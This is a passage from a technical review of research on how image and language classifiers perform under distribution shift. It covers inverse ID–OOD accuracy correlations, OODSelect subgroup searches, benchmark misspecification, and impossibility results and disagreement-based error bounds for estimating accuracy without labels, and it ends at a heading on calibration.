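They started from ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained with different seeds. In each network they froze everything except the last layer, a linear classifier that turns the network's internal features into a decision. They then retrained this layer from scratch with ten different seeds, for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 models.

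To obtain a wider variety, they also trained last layers in groups of 24 with a loss that rewards them for being different:

*L* = *L*_classification + λ*L*_diversity, where *L*_diversity = Σ_*x* Σ_*i*<*j* ∇*g*ᵢ(**h**) · ∇*g*ⱼ(**h**).

Here **h** is the list of features that the frozen network computes for a training image *x*, and *g*ᵢ is the *i*-th classifier's highest score for any answer. The gradient ∇*g*ᵢ measures how strongly each feature affects that score. If two classifiers rely on the same features, their gradients point the same way and the product is large. Minimising the sum therefore pushes the classifiers towards different features, while the first term keeps them accurate on the training data. Teney and colleagues set λ to 10.

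With ordinary retraining, OOD accuracy tended to fall as ID accuracy rose over the epochs. The effect was small, and close-up plots for a second OOD set cover only about two percentage points in each direction. The deliberately varied models covered a much wider range, and their OOD accuracy clearly rose with ID accuracy at first, then fell as ID accuracy kept increasing. This pattern was harder to see for some of the ten starting networks.

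Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because they covered too narrow a set of models. To show this, they plotted only the ordinary models with ten epochs of retraining, with all ten starting networks together. The falling trends vanished, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Adding more types of network may not help much, because different types often learn similar things. Researchers who discard every model below the top validation score also cannot discover that some of those models do better on new data.

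They then examined five more datasets, this time using only standard training methods and recording accuracy after every epoch.

| Task | Shift | Relation between ID and OOD results |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting research abstracts into 172 subjects | Different period | Inverse |
| Telling two kinds of bird apart (Waterbirds) | Typical backgrounds swapped | Inverse |
| Detecting toxic comments (CivilComments) | Misleading link between topic and toxicity | Inverse after full fine-tuning, barely so when only the last layer was trained |
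| Classifying yearbook portraits as male or female | Different period | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
| Predicting hospital readmission | Different period | Mostly positive |

Teney and colleagues count the first four as inverse correlations, which is generous. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset whose makers deliberately swapped the backgrounds. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the OOD result is accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which can fall while average accuracy rises. The research abstracts are the clearest additional case in which average accuracy in-distribution and OOD moved in opposite directions on naturally occurring data.

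### A linear model of the trade-off

Teney and colleagues also show how a reversal can arise in linear regression. The quantity to predict is

*y* = **γ**ᵀ**x**_inv + ε_inv,

where **x**_inv contains the invariant features, whose relation to *y* is the same everywhere, and ε_inv is noise. Each spurious feature is a noisy copy of *y*:

*x*_spu = *y* + αε_spu.

The noise level α differs between ID and OOD data. Adding a spurious feature to a regression fitted on ID data provably lowers the ID error and, if α changes enough, raises the OOD error.

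A small case makes this concrete. Take one feature of each kind, let γ be 1 and give both noise terms a variance of 1. Suppose a model predicts *y* as (1 − *w*)*x*_inv + *w**x*_spu, so that *w* is its reliance on the spurious feature. Its mean squared error is then (1 − *w*)² + *w*²α². If α is 0.5 in the ID data and 2 in the OOD data, the errors are:

| Reliance on the spurious feature (*w*) | ID error | OOD error |
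|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.60 |

Fitting the model to ID data leads to *w* = 0.8, which gives the lowest ID error and by far the highest OOD error in the table. As fitting moves *w* toward 0.8, OOD error first falls and then rises, as it did on Camelyon17. More ID data would not help, since 0.8 minimizes ID error even with unlimited ID data.

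The relation also depends on the size of the shift. If α rose only to 1.2, the fitted model would still do slightly better on the new data than a model that ignored the spurious feature. Teney and colleagues therefore expect rising lines under mild shifts, vertical lines or no trend under larger ones, falling lines under still larger ones, and uniformly poor results under the most severe. They call this ordering informal and add that a developer cannot know in advance where a given task falls.

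### Do deployed models behave this way?

One could object that nobody deploys models like these. The diversity loss is meant to produce varied models, and Teney and colleagues chose its settings to give a wide range of ID accuracies. A developer would discard most of the resulting models. The researchers also applied the loss only to last layers, and they concede that the frequency of inverse correlations is difficult to estimate.

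The reply does not explain the results from ordinary training, though. On Camelyon17, OOD accuracy also declined without the diversity loss, and the five other datasets involved only standard methods. Developers usually choose the number of training epochs by picking the point with the highest validation accuracy. If OOD accuracy rises and then falls, they end up training past its peak.

The reply is stronger on the size of the effect. With ordinary retraining on Camelyon17, the decline was a point or two, whereas models with equal validation accuracy differed by up to 45 points in tests by Miller and colleagues. Underspecification is the much larger problem for forecasting accuracy at a new hospital. The trade-off is also not a fixed property of the task, since other researchers have beaten the best results of Teney and colleagues on both ID and OOD data by building knowledge about the task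 into their models.

### Memorised label noise

Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studies models that fit their training data perfectly, including the mislabelled examples. The features that matter for the task cannot account for a wrong label, so to memorise one, a model has to use nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, such as a speckle in the corner of a photograph. Using them may do little harm on validation data, but a shift that changes them can make correct answers wrong.

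They tested this on satellite images with about 400 fine-tuned networks. They made the geographic region a spurious feature that matched the label in 90% of the training images, and corrupted labels with probability one half. The OOD images came from a later period. Among networks that had fitted the noisy labels perfectly, ID and OOD accuracy were inversely correlated. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and weaker but still positive for networks that had not fully memorised the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early. Noise without the spurious feature produced almost no correlation.

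Their theorem covers a linear classifier that relies on *m* nuisance features, with weights between τ and *M* in size. A shift moves these features by random amounts with spread σ, and on average it pushes them by at least γ against the classifier's decision. Let *C* be the highest score that the classifier gives to any input before the shift. If *C* is smaller than *m*τγ, the shift overturns a positive decision with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

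Γ = *m*(τγ − *C*/*m*)² / (2σ²*M*²).

For example, if all the nuisance weights are 0.1, with *C* = 1, γ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the guaranteed probability is 22% with 50 nuisance features and 99% with 100.

More training data can lower OOD accuracy when some labels are wrong. If 20% of labels are wrong, 300 training examples contain about 60 errors and 3,000 contain about 600, and a model needs more nuisance features to memorise the additional errors. Sanyal and colleagues simulated a task with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features. As the training set grew, ID accuracy rose with or without label noise, but OOD accuracy rose with clean labels and fell with noisy ones.

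However, Sanyal and colleagues used the trained model's weights to design the shift in this simulation, pushing each nuisance feature in the direction that would hurt the model. When they turned the shift towards a right angle to the weights, which is roughly where a random shift would lie in 300 dimensions, the positive correlation came back. The simulation therefore gives little reason to expect that more data will hurt under an ordinary shift. The shift in the satellite experiment was not tailored to the models, but the amount of label noise was extreme. A developer can at least check for the warning sign, 100% training accuracy on labels known to contain errors.

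### From one OOD test to another

A developer who distrusts the validation score may run an OOD test and hope that the result carries over to other new data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, from December 2025, examines whether such results carry over for language models. The task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. The researchers fine-tuned seven models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters, on at most 128 examples from one dataset. They tested each model on that dataset and seven others at several checkpoints during fine-tuning.

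To discount the influence of ID accuracy on both OOD scores, the researchers computed partial correlations:

1. For each OOD test, fit a smooth curve that predicts a checkpoint's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.
2. Subtract the predicted accuracy from the measured accuracy. A checkpoint that scores 74% where the curve predicts 70% has a residual of +4 points.
3. Correlate the residuals from one OOD test with those from another.

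The residual is a form of effective robustness, measured against a curve fitted to a model's checkpoints. A positive partial correlation means that checkpoints that do unexpectedly well on one test also tend to do unexpectedly well on the other.

The partial correlations between tests followed no general pattern. Some pairs of tests had strong positive correlations and others had negative ones, and the same pair could be positive for one model and negative for another. Larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones. Final accuracies also varied by test. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the largest OPT and OLMo2 models scored 86% and 84% on MNLI, a similar dataset. On questions from science exams, OPT scored 77% and OLMo2 scored 61%. On PAWS, a set of deceptively similar sentence pairs, OLMo2 scored 70% and OPT scored 50%, which is chance level.

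Some of the inconsistency may be noise. OPT models stayed close to chance (50%) on several of the tests, and residuals at chance accuracy are mostly random. The study also covers only one task, and its models date from 2022 and 2024, so the results may not carry over to the much stronger models of 2026.

The findings seem to conflict with those of Wenzel and colleagues, who found that accuracy on other OOD data was the best predictor, even after adjusting for ID accuracy. But their study compared thousands of separately fine-tuned networks and, where a task had several other OOD datasets, averaged the results over all of them. The language-model study compared checkpoints of the same model on one pair of tests at a time, and three of the tests contain examples designed to defeat shortcuts. An average over several OOD datasets that resemble the expected deployment data is therefore likely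 to be a better guide than any single OOD test.

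## How averages hide groups on which better models do worse

Accuracy on new data can rise with ID accuracy across a whole test set while it falls on a large part of that set. Suppose a new hospital supplies 1,000 labelled scans, 600 from portable machines and 400 from fixed ones, and a developer runs three models on them:

| Model | ID accuracy | All 1,000 new scans | 600 portable scans | 400 fixed scans |
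|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| B | 85% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 90% | 75% | 65% | 90% |

Over all the new scans, the three models lie exactly on a rising line. Each successive model gets 80 more of the fixed scans right and 30 fewer of the portable ones, a net gain of 50. A developer who releases model C and forecasts 75% accuracy will be right about the hospital as a whole. But on the portable scans, which make up 60% of the total, C is the worst of the three models, and its accuracy is ten points below the forecast.

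### How OODSelect works

In this example the hospital knows which machine took each scan. Often nobody has recorded the attribute that matters. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduce OODSelect, a method that looks for such groups without any record of this kind:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data, and measure each model's accuracy on held-out ID data.
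2. Run every model on every labelled OOD example, recording 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Fix a subset size *S*, for instance 1,000 images.
4. Search for the *S* examples on which OOD accuracy is most negatively correlated with ID accuracy across the models, with both accuracies on the probit scale.
5. Recompute the correlation on those examples using models that played no part in the search.

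There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives each example *j* a weight *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

corr(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(*S* − Σⱼ *s*ⱼ)².

The second term keeps the sum of the weights close to *S*. This search can miss good solutions. For one Camelyon17 hospital, it found a subset of 5,000 images with a correlation of −0.99, but the subset of 2,500 it found had a correlation of 0.07. A random half of the 5,000 images would probably have had a much more negative correlation. Inverse subsets larger than the ones it found may therefore exist.

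### What the search found

Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as inverse. The table gives the largest subset with an inverse correlation that they found for each dataset. The last column uses only the models' ranks, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it.

| OOD data | Examples | Correlation on all | Largest inverse subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
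|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
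| PACS (sketches of objects) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The most striking result comes from chest X-rays. The team trained 1,800 models on four public collections to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection from a single institution. In the paper's main text, the correlation between performance on the original collections and performance on the fifth is 0.86 for the full fifth collection but −0.60 for a subset of 55,000 images, where models that did better on the original collections tended to do worse. The detailed results give slightly different values for these two correlations. They also show the correlation reaching −0.99 on a subset of 30,000 images and disappearing at 60,000.

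On Terra Incognita, the correlation was −0.77 for a subset of 1,000 images. The subset includes partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the images left out look more like the training data, with the animal centred and in daylight.

The evidence is weaker for PACS and hospital 5, where the rank correlation on the subset is positive, so the inverse relation depends on a few extreme models. Salaudeen and colleagues say that outlying models do not drive their results, and the rank correlations for chest X-rays and CivilComments support this.

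A subset can also have a negative correlation even if better models do better on many of its members. If the developer in the invented example adds 100 fixed scans to the 600 portable ones, each step up in ID accuracy gains 20 right answers on the fixed scans and loses 30 on the portable ones, so accuracy on all 700 still falls. The 55,000 chest X-rays may likewise be a mixture, with better models doing so much worse on a core group that it outweighs the rest.

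Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations alone don't support a claim that strong. A correlation of −0.46 describes a loose tendency among many models, so the best model on average need not be the worst on the new data. Correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost. If accuracy on the portable scans had slipped from 75% to 74.9% and then 74.8%, the correlation would still be close to −1, even though the hospital would hardly notice the difference.

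In their preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation on whole test sets "is often an artifact" of pooling dissimilar examples. In the published abstract, they write "can be an artifact", which fits the mixed results better.

### Would any search find a bad subset?

A search through tens of thousands of examples will always turn up some that weak models happened to get right and strong models happened to get wrong. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues split the models at random, using 60% for the search, 20% to choose its settings, and the remaining 20% to compute the reported correlations. If the search had found only chance results, the inverse relation would have vanished in that last 20%.

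The new models could still be closely related to the old ones, such as two sizes of the same network, and related models tend to make the same mistakes. The team therefore repeated the test with separate model families for the search and the test, for instance with ResNets only in the search and vision transformers only in the test. The inverse relation on chest X-rays weakened but did not disappear.

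These checks use held-out models, but the search and the final test use the same images. They support the prediction that another similar model will show the reversal on these 55,000 X-rays, but do not establish that next year's patients will include a similar group or that a hospital could recognise its members. The chest X-ray subset differed from the full set in its proportions of sex, race, medical devices and certain conditions of the lung lining, but these differences do not define the group. When the researchers had AI models describe the subsets of other datasets, the descriptions were inconsistent.

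Random subsets served as a second control. The correlation was 0.84 on 55,000 random chest X-rays and 0.89 on 1,000 random Terra Incognita images, almost the same as on the full sets. The smaller number of images therefore does not produce the reversal. This control does not measure the effect of searching for a subset, since the random subsets were chosen without a search.

The third control used the examples that the most models got wrong. An image that nearly every model gets wrong cannot separate good models from bad ones, and the correlation on the 1,000 hardest chest X-rays was zero. The inverse subsets are therefore more than collections of hard images. Difficulty may still contribute, since the correlation on the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays was −0.44.

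Wrong labels may explain part of the effect. Suppose a scan shows disease but is labeled healthy. A model that detects such disease 70% of the time matches the wrong label 30% of the time, while a model that detects it 90% of the time matches the label only 10%. The better model scores worse, so OODSelect would tend to pick this scan. The chest X-ray collections also followed different annotation guidelines. A model that has learned the training collections' conventions especially well may depart more often from the new hospital's. This would be concept shift and need not involve a spurious feature.

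One result is evidence against simple labelling errors as the explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested general vision-language models without training them on the ID data, and the correlation for these models stayed positive on the selected subsets, between 0.62 and 1.00. If the labels were simply wrong, better models of this type should have scored worse too. But some of these models may have seen the public datasets during their original training, so the comparison is not fully reliable.

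OODSelect is more useful for auditing than for forecasting before a first release, because it needs labels for the OOD data and as many as 4,200 trained models per dataset. A developer can't avoid this work by looking for unusual inputs instead. When the researchers picked the images least similar to the training data, the correlation was often positive.

### Do benchmarks with a straight line test for spurious features?

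Researchers have designed many training methods to stop models from relying on spurious features. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine methods on seven datasets and found that ordinary training, which minimises average error on the training examples, did as well as the best of them when done carefully. Combined with accuracy on the line, this result could suggest that spurious features do little harm in practice.

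In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem lies in the datasets. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the training data, including spurious ones, and still do well on the out-of-distribution data. Results on such a benchmark cannot show whether a model relies on spurious features.

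They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states in words that, outside the training distribution, the correlation between the spurious feature and the label must reverse, or the feature's signal must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. Accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold.

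Coloured digits make the condition concrete. Suppose a digit's colour agrees with its label in 90% of the training images, while its shape gives the right label 75% of the time everywhere. A model that uses only colour then has 90% ID accuracy, and one that uses only shape has 75%. Their OOD accuracy depends on the new images:

| Colour agrees with label in the new data | Colour-only model | Shape-only model |
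|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 70% | 70% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 75% |

In the first row, the colour model still scores higher, so the test favours reliance on colour. In the second, colour has become less reliable than shape, which is enough to change the models' ranking even though the correlation between colour and label has not reversed. In the third, colour usually points to the wrong label.

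*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard methods did poorly on ColoredMNIST images in which the relation between colour and label was reversed, and well on the others. Adding another training source in which the relation was mostly reversed brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy.

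Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. A model can learn to look for the tube, much as Epic's first sepsis model relied on antibiotic orders, and then miss undiagnosed patients, who have no tube. Testing at a second hospital will not expose the problem if its X-rays also come mostly from treated patients.

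Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the leading OOD datasets they examined still show accuracy on the line. They recommend that researchers prefer datasets without it, and suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that can change previously stable correlations.

However, a benchmark is not necessarily a good test just because its results do not fall on a line. The scatter on Camelyon17 comes partly from underspecification and from too few independent slides. Benchmarks built to test for spurious features can also conflict. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best methods on one such benchmark did poorly on another, and advise practitioners to use the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

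Another, simpler explanation for the straight lines is that many real shifts are mild. Someone might use the model at a second hospital that mostly X-rays treated patients, and a tube detector would have good average accuracy there. Similarly, in the linear model of Teney and colleagues, using the spurious feature still helps when the shift is small. This explanation requires only that the spurious correlations in the benchmarks mostly persist, so the benchmarks need not be defective.

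The benchmarks cannot show how often harmful reversals happen in practice, because they are not a random sample of deployments. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates diversity shift, in which new data have unfamiliar features, such as a different drawing style, from correlation shift, in which a feature's relation to the label changes. It notes that researchers had worked extensively on datasets dominated by diversity shift and had only recently turned to spurious correlations.

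Whether a benchmark is suitable therefore depends on what the developer wants to predict. Ordinary scans from another hospital are a good test of average accuracy at a similar hospital, while a test set with every spurious correlation reversed would greatly underestimate it. But if doctors will use the model to find undiagnosed collapsed lungs, the developer needs X-rays of untreated patients. With just 300 of these, the developer could measure an accuracy near 80% to within about 4.5 percentage points, but could test on thousands more X-rays from the usual mix of patients and still miss the model's reliance on chest tubes.

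## Why no estimator works for every kind of shift

Labels are often the scarcest part of deployment data. A hospital may produce thousands of X-rays a week, but a radiologist has to read each one before anyone can score a model on it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs. A developer has a fixed model *f*, labelled validation data and unlabelled deployment data, and wants to know how often *f* will be wrong after release.

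With enough data, the developer can learn the joint distribution of inputs and labels in validation, *p*_val(*x*, *y*), and the distribution of inputs at deployment, *p*_dep(*x*). But the error at deployment is

error = Σ_*x* *p*_dep(*x*) × P_dep(*y* ≠ *f*(*x*) | *x*),

and the last factor depends on *p*_dep(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the input. Unlabelled inputs contain no direct information about it.

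### The impossibility result

Garg and colleagues proved that this gap cannot be closed in general. They showed that the deployment accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if *p*_val(*x*, *y*), *p*_dep(*x*) and the assumptions about the shift leave only one possible *p*_dep(*y* | *x*) (Proposition 1). Estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the deployment data.

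One direction of the proof is immediate, since a known *p*_dep(*y* | *x*) can be substituted into the formula above. For the other direction, take a task with two classes, 0 and 1, and suppose that two different versions of *p*_dep(*y* | *x*), called *p* and *p*′, both fit everything the developer knows. Build a model that predicts class 0 wherever *p* makes class 1 more likely than *p*′ does, and class 1 wherever *p* makes it less likely. This model is wrong more often under *p* on every input where the two versions differ, so its overall error is higher under *p*, although the developer's data are the same in both cases.

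It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for all kinds of shift without assumptions about the classifier (Corollary 1). A method gives the same estimate for the same data, so it must be wrong for at least one of the two versions.

### One set of inputs, two error rates

Suppose two classes are equally common in validation. A feature B appears in 90% of class 1 and 30% of class 0, and the model predicts class 1 when B is present and class 0 otherwise. It misclassifies 10% of class 1 and 30% of class 0, so its validation error is 20%. At deployment, B appears in 84% of inputs, up from 60% in validation.

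If this is a covariate shift, B means what it meant before. In validation, 75% of inputs with B belonged to class 1, as did 12.5% of those without it, and both figures still apply. If it is a label shift, B is still present in 90% of class 1 and 30% of class 0, so class 1 must have grown to 90% of inputs, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Per 1,000 deployment inputs, the two assumptions imply:

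| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| B present, class 1 (model right) | 630 | 810 |
| B present, class 0 (model wrong) | 210 | 30 |
| B absent, class 0 (model right) | 140 | 70 |
| B absent, class 1 (model wrong) | 20 | 90 |
| Error | 23% | 12% |

The model performs worse under one assumption and better under the other. Both columns have 840 inputs with B and 160 without, so collecting more unlabelled inputs would not help the developer choose between the two assumptions.

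Neither assumption gives the higher error estimate for every model. A model that always predicts class 0 would have an error of 65% under covariate shift and 90% under label shift. The proof would construct this model here, because label shift makes class 1 more likely both with and without B. If the meaning of B can change freely, any error from 0% to 100% is possible.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. If B appeared in 95% of deployment inputs, no mixture of the two classes could produce that share, whereas covariate shift could produce any share. Labelling 50 deployment inputs with B would help much more, because about 12 should be from class 0 under covariate shift and about two under label shift.

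### Importance weighting

A developer who assumes one kind of shift can estimate the deployment error by importance weighting, which weights each validation example so that the weighted set resembles the deployment data. The weight is *p*_dep(*x*)/*p*_val(*x*) under covariate shift and *p*_dep(*y*)/*p*_val(*y*) under label shift. The estimated error is the weighted share of validation examples that the model gets wrong.

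In the example, 1,000 validation inputs include 150 errors on class 0 (with B) and 50 errors on class 1 (without B).

| Assumption | Weight of the 150 errors | Weight of the 50 errors | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.84/0.60 = 1.4 | 0.16/0.40 = 0.4 | 210 + 20 = 230 |
| Label shift | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 | 30 + 90 = 120 |

Under label shift, the developer must first estimate the new class shares from unlabelled inputs, which are a mixture of the classes' old distributions in unknown proportions. Lecestre (2025) notes in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* that these proportions are not identifiable without a further condition. Garg and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which is that the classes' distributions are linearly independent, so none is a weighted combination of the others. If B appeared in 60% of both classes, it would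 appear in 60% of deployment inputs whatever the class shares were, so its frequency could not be used to estimate them.

Other assumptions can also make the problem solvable. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) proves that the deployment distribution is identifiable when the label and some features shift together. The proof requires that the remaining features keep the same distribution given the label and the shifted features, and that a similar independence condition holds.

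Importance weighting under covariate shift also requires validation data to include every kind of input that appears at deployment. For a new kind, *p*_val(*x*) is zero and the weight is undefined. If 20% of deployment inputs are of a new kind, the model could be right on all or none of them, so its overall accuracy could fall anywhere in a range of 20 percentage points. Inputs that are rare in validation cause a milder form of the problem. If ten validation examples represent 20% of deployment inputs, each one the model gets wrong adds two percentage points to the estimated error rate.

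Garg and colleagues tested importance weighting on four image benchmarks whose broad classes contain several subtypes. Since hardly any image occurs twice, they grouped images by the model's confidence and weighted the groups. The accuracy estimates were off by an average of 11 to 17 percentage points when the deployment images showed the same subtypes as the training images, and by 22 to 32 points when they showed new subtypes.

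### Safe answers and useful ones

Without labels, a developer who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can still safely say that the error is at most 100%, but that bound is uninformative. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for classifiers that may return several labels, such as "flu or cold". For every class, the returned set should include the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. A classifier can meet this goal by always returning every label, but that doesn't help a doctor make a diagnosis.

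Han and colleagues construct two deployment distributions with identical inputs but different labels. Without deployment labels, any rule that meets its target on both must return unnecessarily large prediction sets on one. Labelled deployment examples solve this problem. With ten classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 57 labelled examples per class, and it includes any class with fewer in every set. They add that their result does not rule out label-free guarantees when an assumption connects the old data to the new.

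### Searching for the worst plausible labels

Saurabh Garg, the lead author of the impossibility result, later helped develop an upper bound on the error that relies on a weaker assumption than a named kind of shift. The method of Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, starts from the fact that a model's error is its rate of disagreement with the true labels. For any second classifier *g*, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

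Δ(*f*, *g*) = (disagreement of *f* and *g* on deployment data) − (disagreement of *f* and *g* on validation data).

If *g* were the true labelling rule, Δ would be exactly the rise in error from validation to deployment. That rule is unknown, so the method searches for a classifier that would imply a large rise:

1. Freeze the model's network and add a new linear layer, called the critic, on top of its internal features or its logits (the raw scores it gives each class).
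2. Train the critic to agree with the model on validation inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs.
3. Measure both disagreement rates on inputs held out from the critic's training, and subtract to get Δ.
4. Add Δ to the validation error, together with a correction for sampling error.

With *n*_val validation and *n*_dep deployment examples, the correction is √((*n*_val + 4*n*_dep) ln(1/δ) / (2*n*_val*n*_dep)), where δ is the accepted probability that sampling error makes the bound fail. Suppose a model has 10% validation error, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of validation inputs and 22% of deployment inputs. With 5,000 examples of each kind and δ = 1%, the correction is about 5 points, and the bound is 10 + (22 − 2) + 5 = 35%.

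The bound holds only if the true labelling rule's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. Rosenfeld and Garg defend this assumption by pointing out that the critic is trained to make a particular model look bad, whereas the true labels are not chosen for that purpose. They also cite evidence that a simple linear layer on existing features can be accurate under large shifts. But they acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The reason to trust it on a new shift is therefore how often it has held before.

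In the two-class example, the worst critic that uses only B always predicts class 0. It disagrees with the model on 60% of validation inputs and 84% of deployment inputs, so the bound before the correction is 20 + (84 − 60) = 44%, well above both 23% and 12%. If B came to indicate class 0 at deployment, the error could exceed 84% and the bound would fail.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets with δ = 1%. The table compares it with Average Thresholded Confidence, an estimate based on the model's confidence. "Held" means the true error was no higher than predicted. The gap is the average distance between the true and predicted error, in percentage points.

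| Method | Held | Gap | Held, domain-adversarial models | Gap, domain-adversarial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 15.0 | 75.0% | 9.4 |
| Critic on logits, no sampling correction | 75.6% | 8.3 | 41.7% | 6.4 |
| Average Thresholded Confidence | 30.0% | 6.7 | 18.3% | 8.4 |

Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the weakness on domain-adversarial models. Developers train these models to represent validation and deployment inputs similarly, so the critic has little to use when it tries to agree with the model on validation inputs and disagree with it on deployment inputs.

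A developer could instead add a safety margin to a more accurate estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg tuned such margins on all but one dataset and applied them to the remaining one. The resulting estimates were somewhat less reliable than intended and had larger average gaps than the critic's bound.

Small samples also make the bound loose. Some of the shifts had only 68 test images, and at that size the correction alone is at least 18 points.

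### Discounting the overlap

In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) tried to tighten the bound. Validation and deployment data often overlap, and on inputs common to both, the training objective rewards the critic for both agreeing and disagreeing, which can make it more pessimistic than necessary. Their overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD) uses another classifier to estimate the probability that an input comes from deployment rather than validation. It then multiplies the critic's reward for disagreeing on each deployment input by this probability, so the reward is smaller on inputs that resemble validation data.

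This also requires that, within the overlap, the model's errors contribute no more to the total at deployment than in validation. That can fail in the two-class example. Inputs with and without B are common in both datasets, so all inputs lie in the overlap. The critic then makes the same predictions as the model, and the bound is 20% plus a correction that vanishes with unlimited data. A bound of 20% holds under label shift, where the error is 12%, but fails under covariate shift, where it is 23%.

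In Mishra and Liu's tests on models without domain-adversarial training, ODD with logits reduced the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of bounds that held fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, although they had set δ to 1%. When ODD failed and the older bound held, ODD underestimated the error by only 2.5 points on average. A hospital that must not underestimate errors might still prefer the older, looser bound.

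Both methods also train the critic to maximise a smooth substitute for the number of disagreements, because small changes to the critic usually leave the number itself unchanged. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, optimising this substitute perfectly can still miss the largest discrepancy, which makes the bound too low. With ten classes, for example, a critic that perfectly optimises the older method's substitute agrees with the model on inputs up to 1.8 times as common at deployment as in validation, even though disagreeing would increase the discrepancy.

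Marchant and colleagues proposed a substitute without this flaw and compared it with Rosenfeld and Garg's on 130 combinations of shift and model. The new substitute gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them and reduced the number of failed bounds for domain-adversarial models from 13 to 6. However, when they made small changes to deployment images meant to make the bound fail, it failed more often as the share of altered images grew, even with the new substitute.

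### Accuracy on the shifts that occur

The impossibility result covers every possible shift, including ones where the labels change arbitrarily while the inputs stay the same. It does not show that such shifts are common, or that a given method will do badly on scans from a new hospital. Average Thresholded Confidence has no general guarantee, but in tests by Garg and colleagues its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on natural shifts from ImageNet, 1.6 on product reviews and 2.7 on satellite images.

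Rosenfeld and Garg argue that anyone who relies on such a record implicitly assumes that whatever made the method work will also hold for future shifts. This assumption can fail on the benchmarks with subtypes. On Living-17, a benchmark of broad classes of living things, the same method was off by 4.2 points on average when the deployment images showed familiar subtypes and by 11.4 points when they showed new ones.

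## Estimating accuracy from a model's confidence

Average Thresholded Confidence is one of a family of estimators that use the model's own confidence in place of labels. The softmax function turns a classifier's raw scores, or logits, *z*₁, …, *z*ₖ into probabilities by dividing each e^*z*ⱼ by the sum of all *k* exponentials. The model's confidence is usually the highest of these probabilities. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, for example, the model chooses the first class with 87% confidence.

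### Calibration and average confidence

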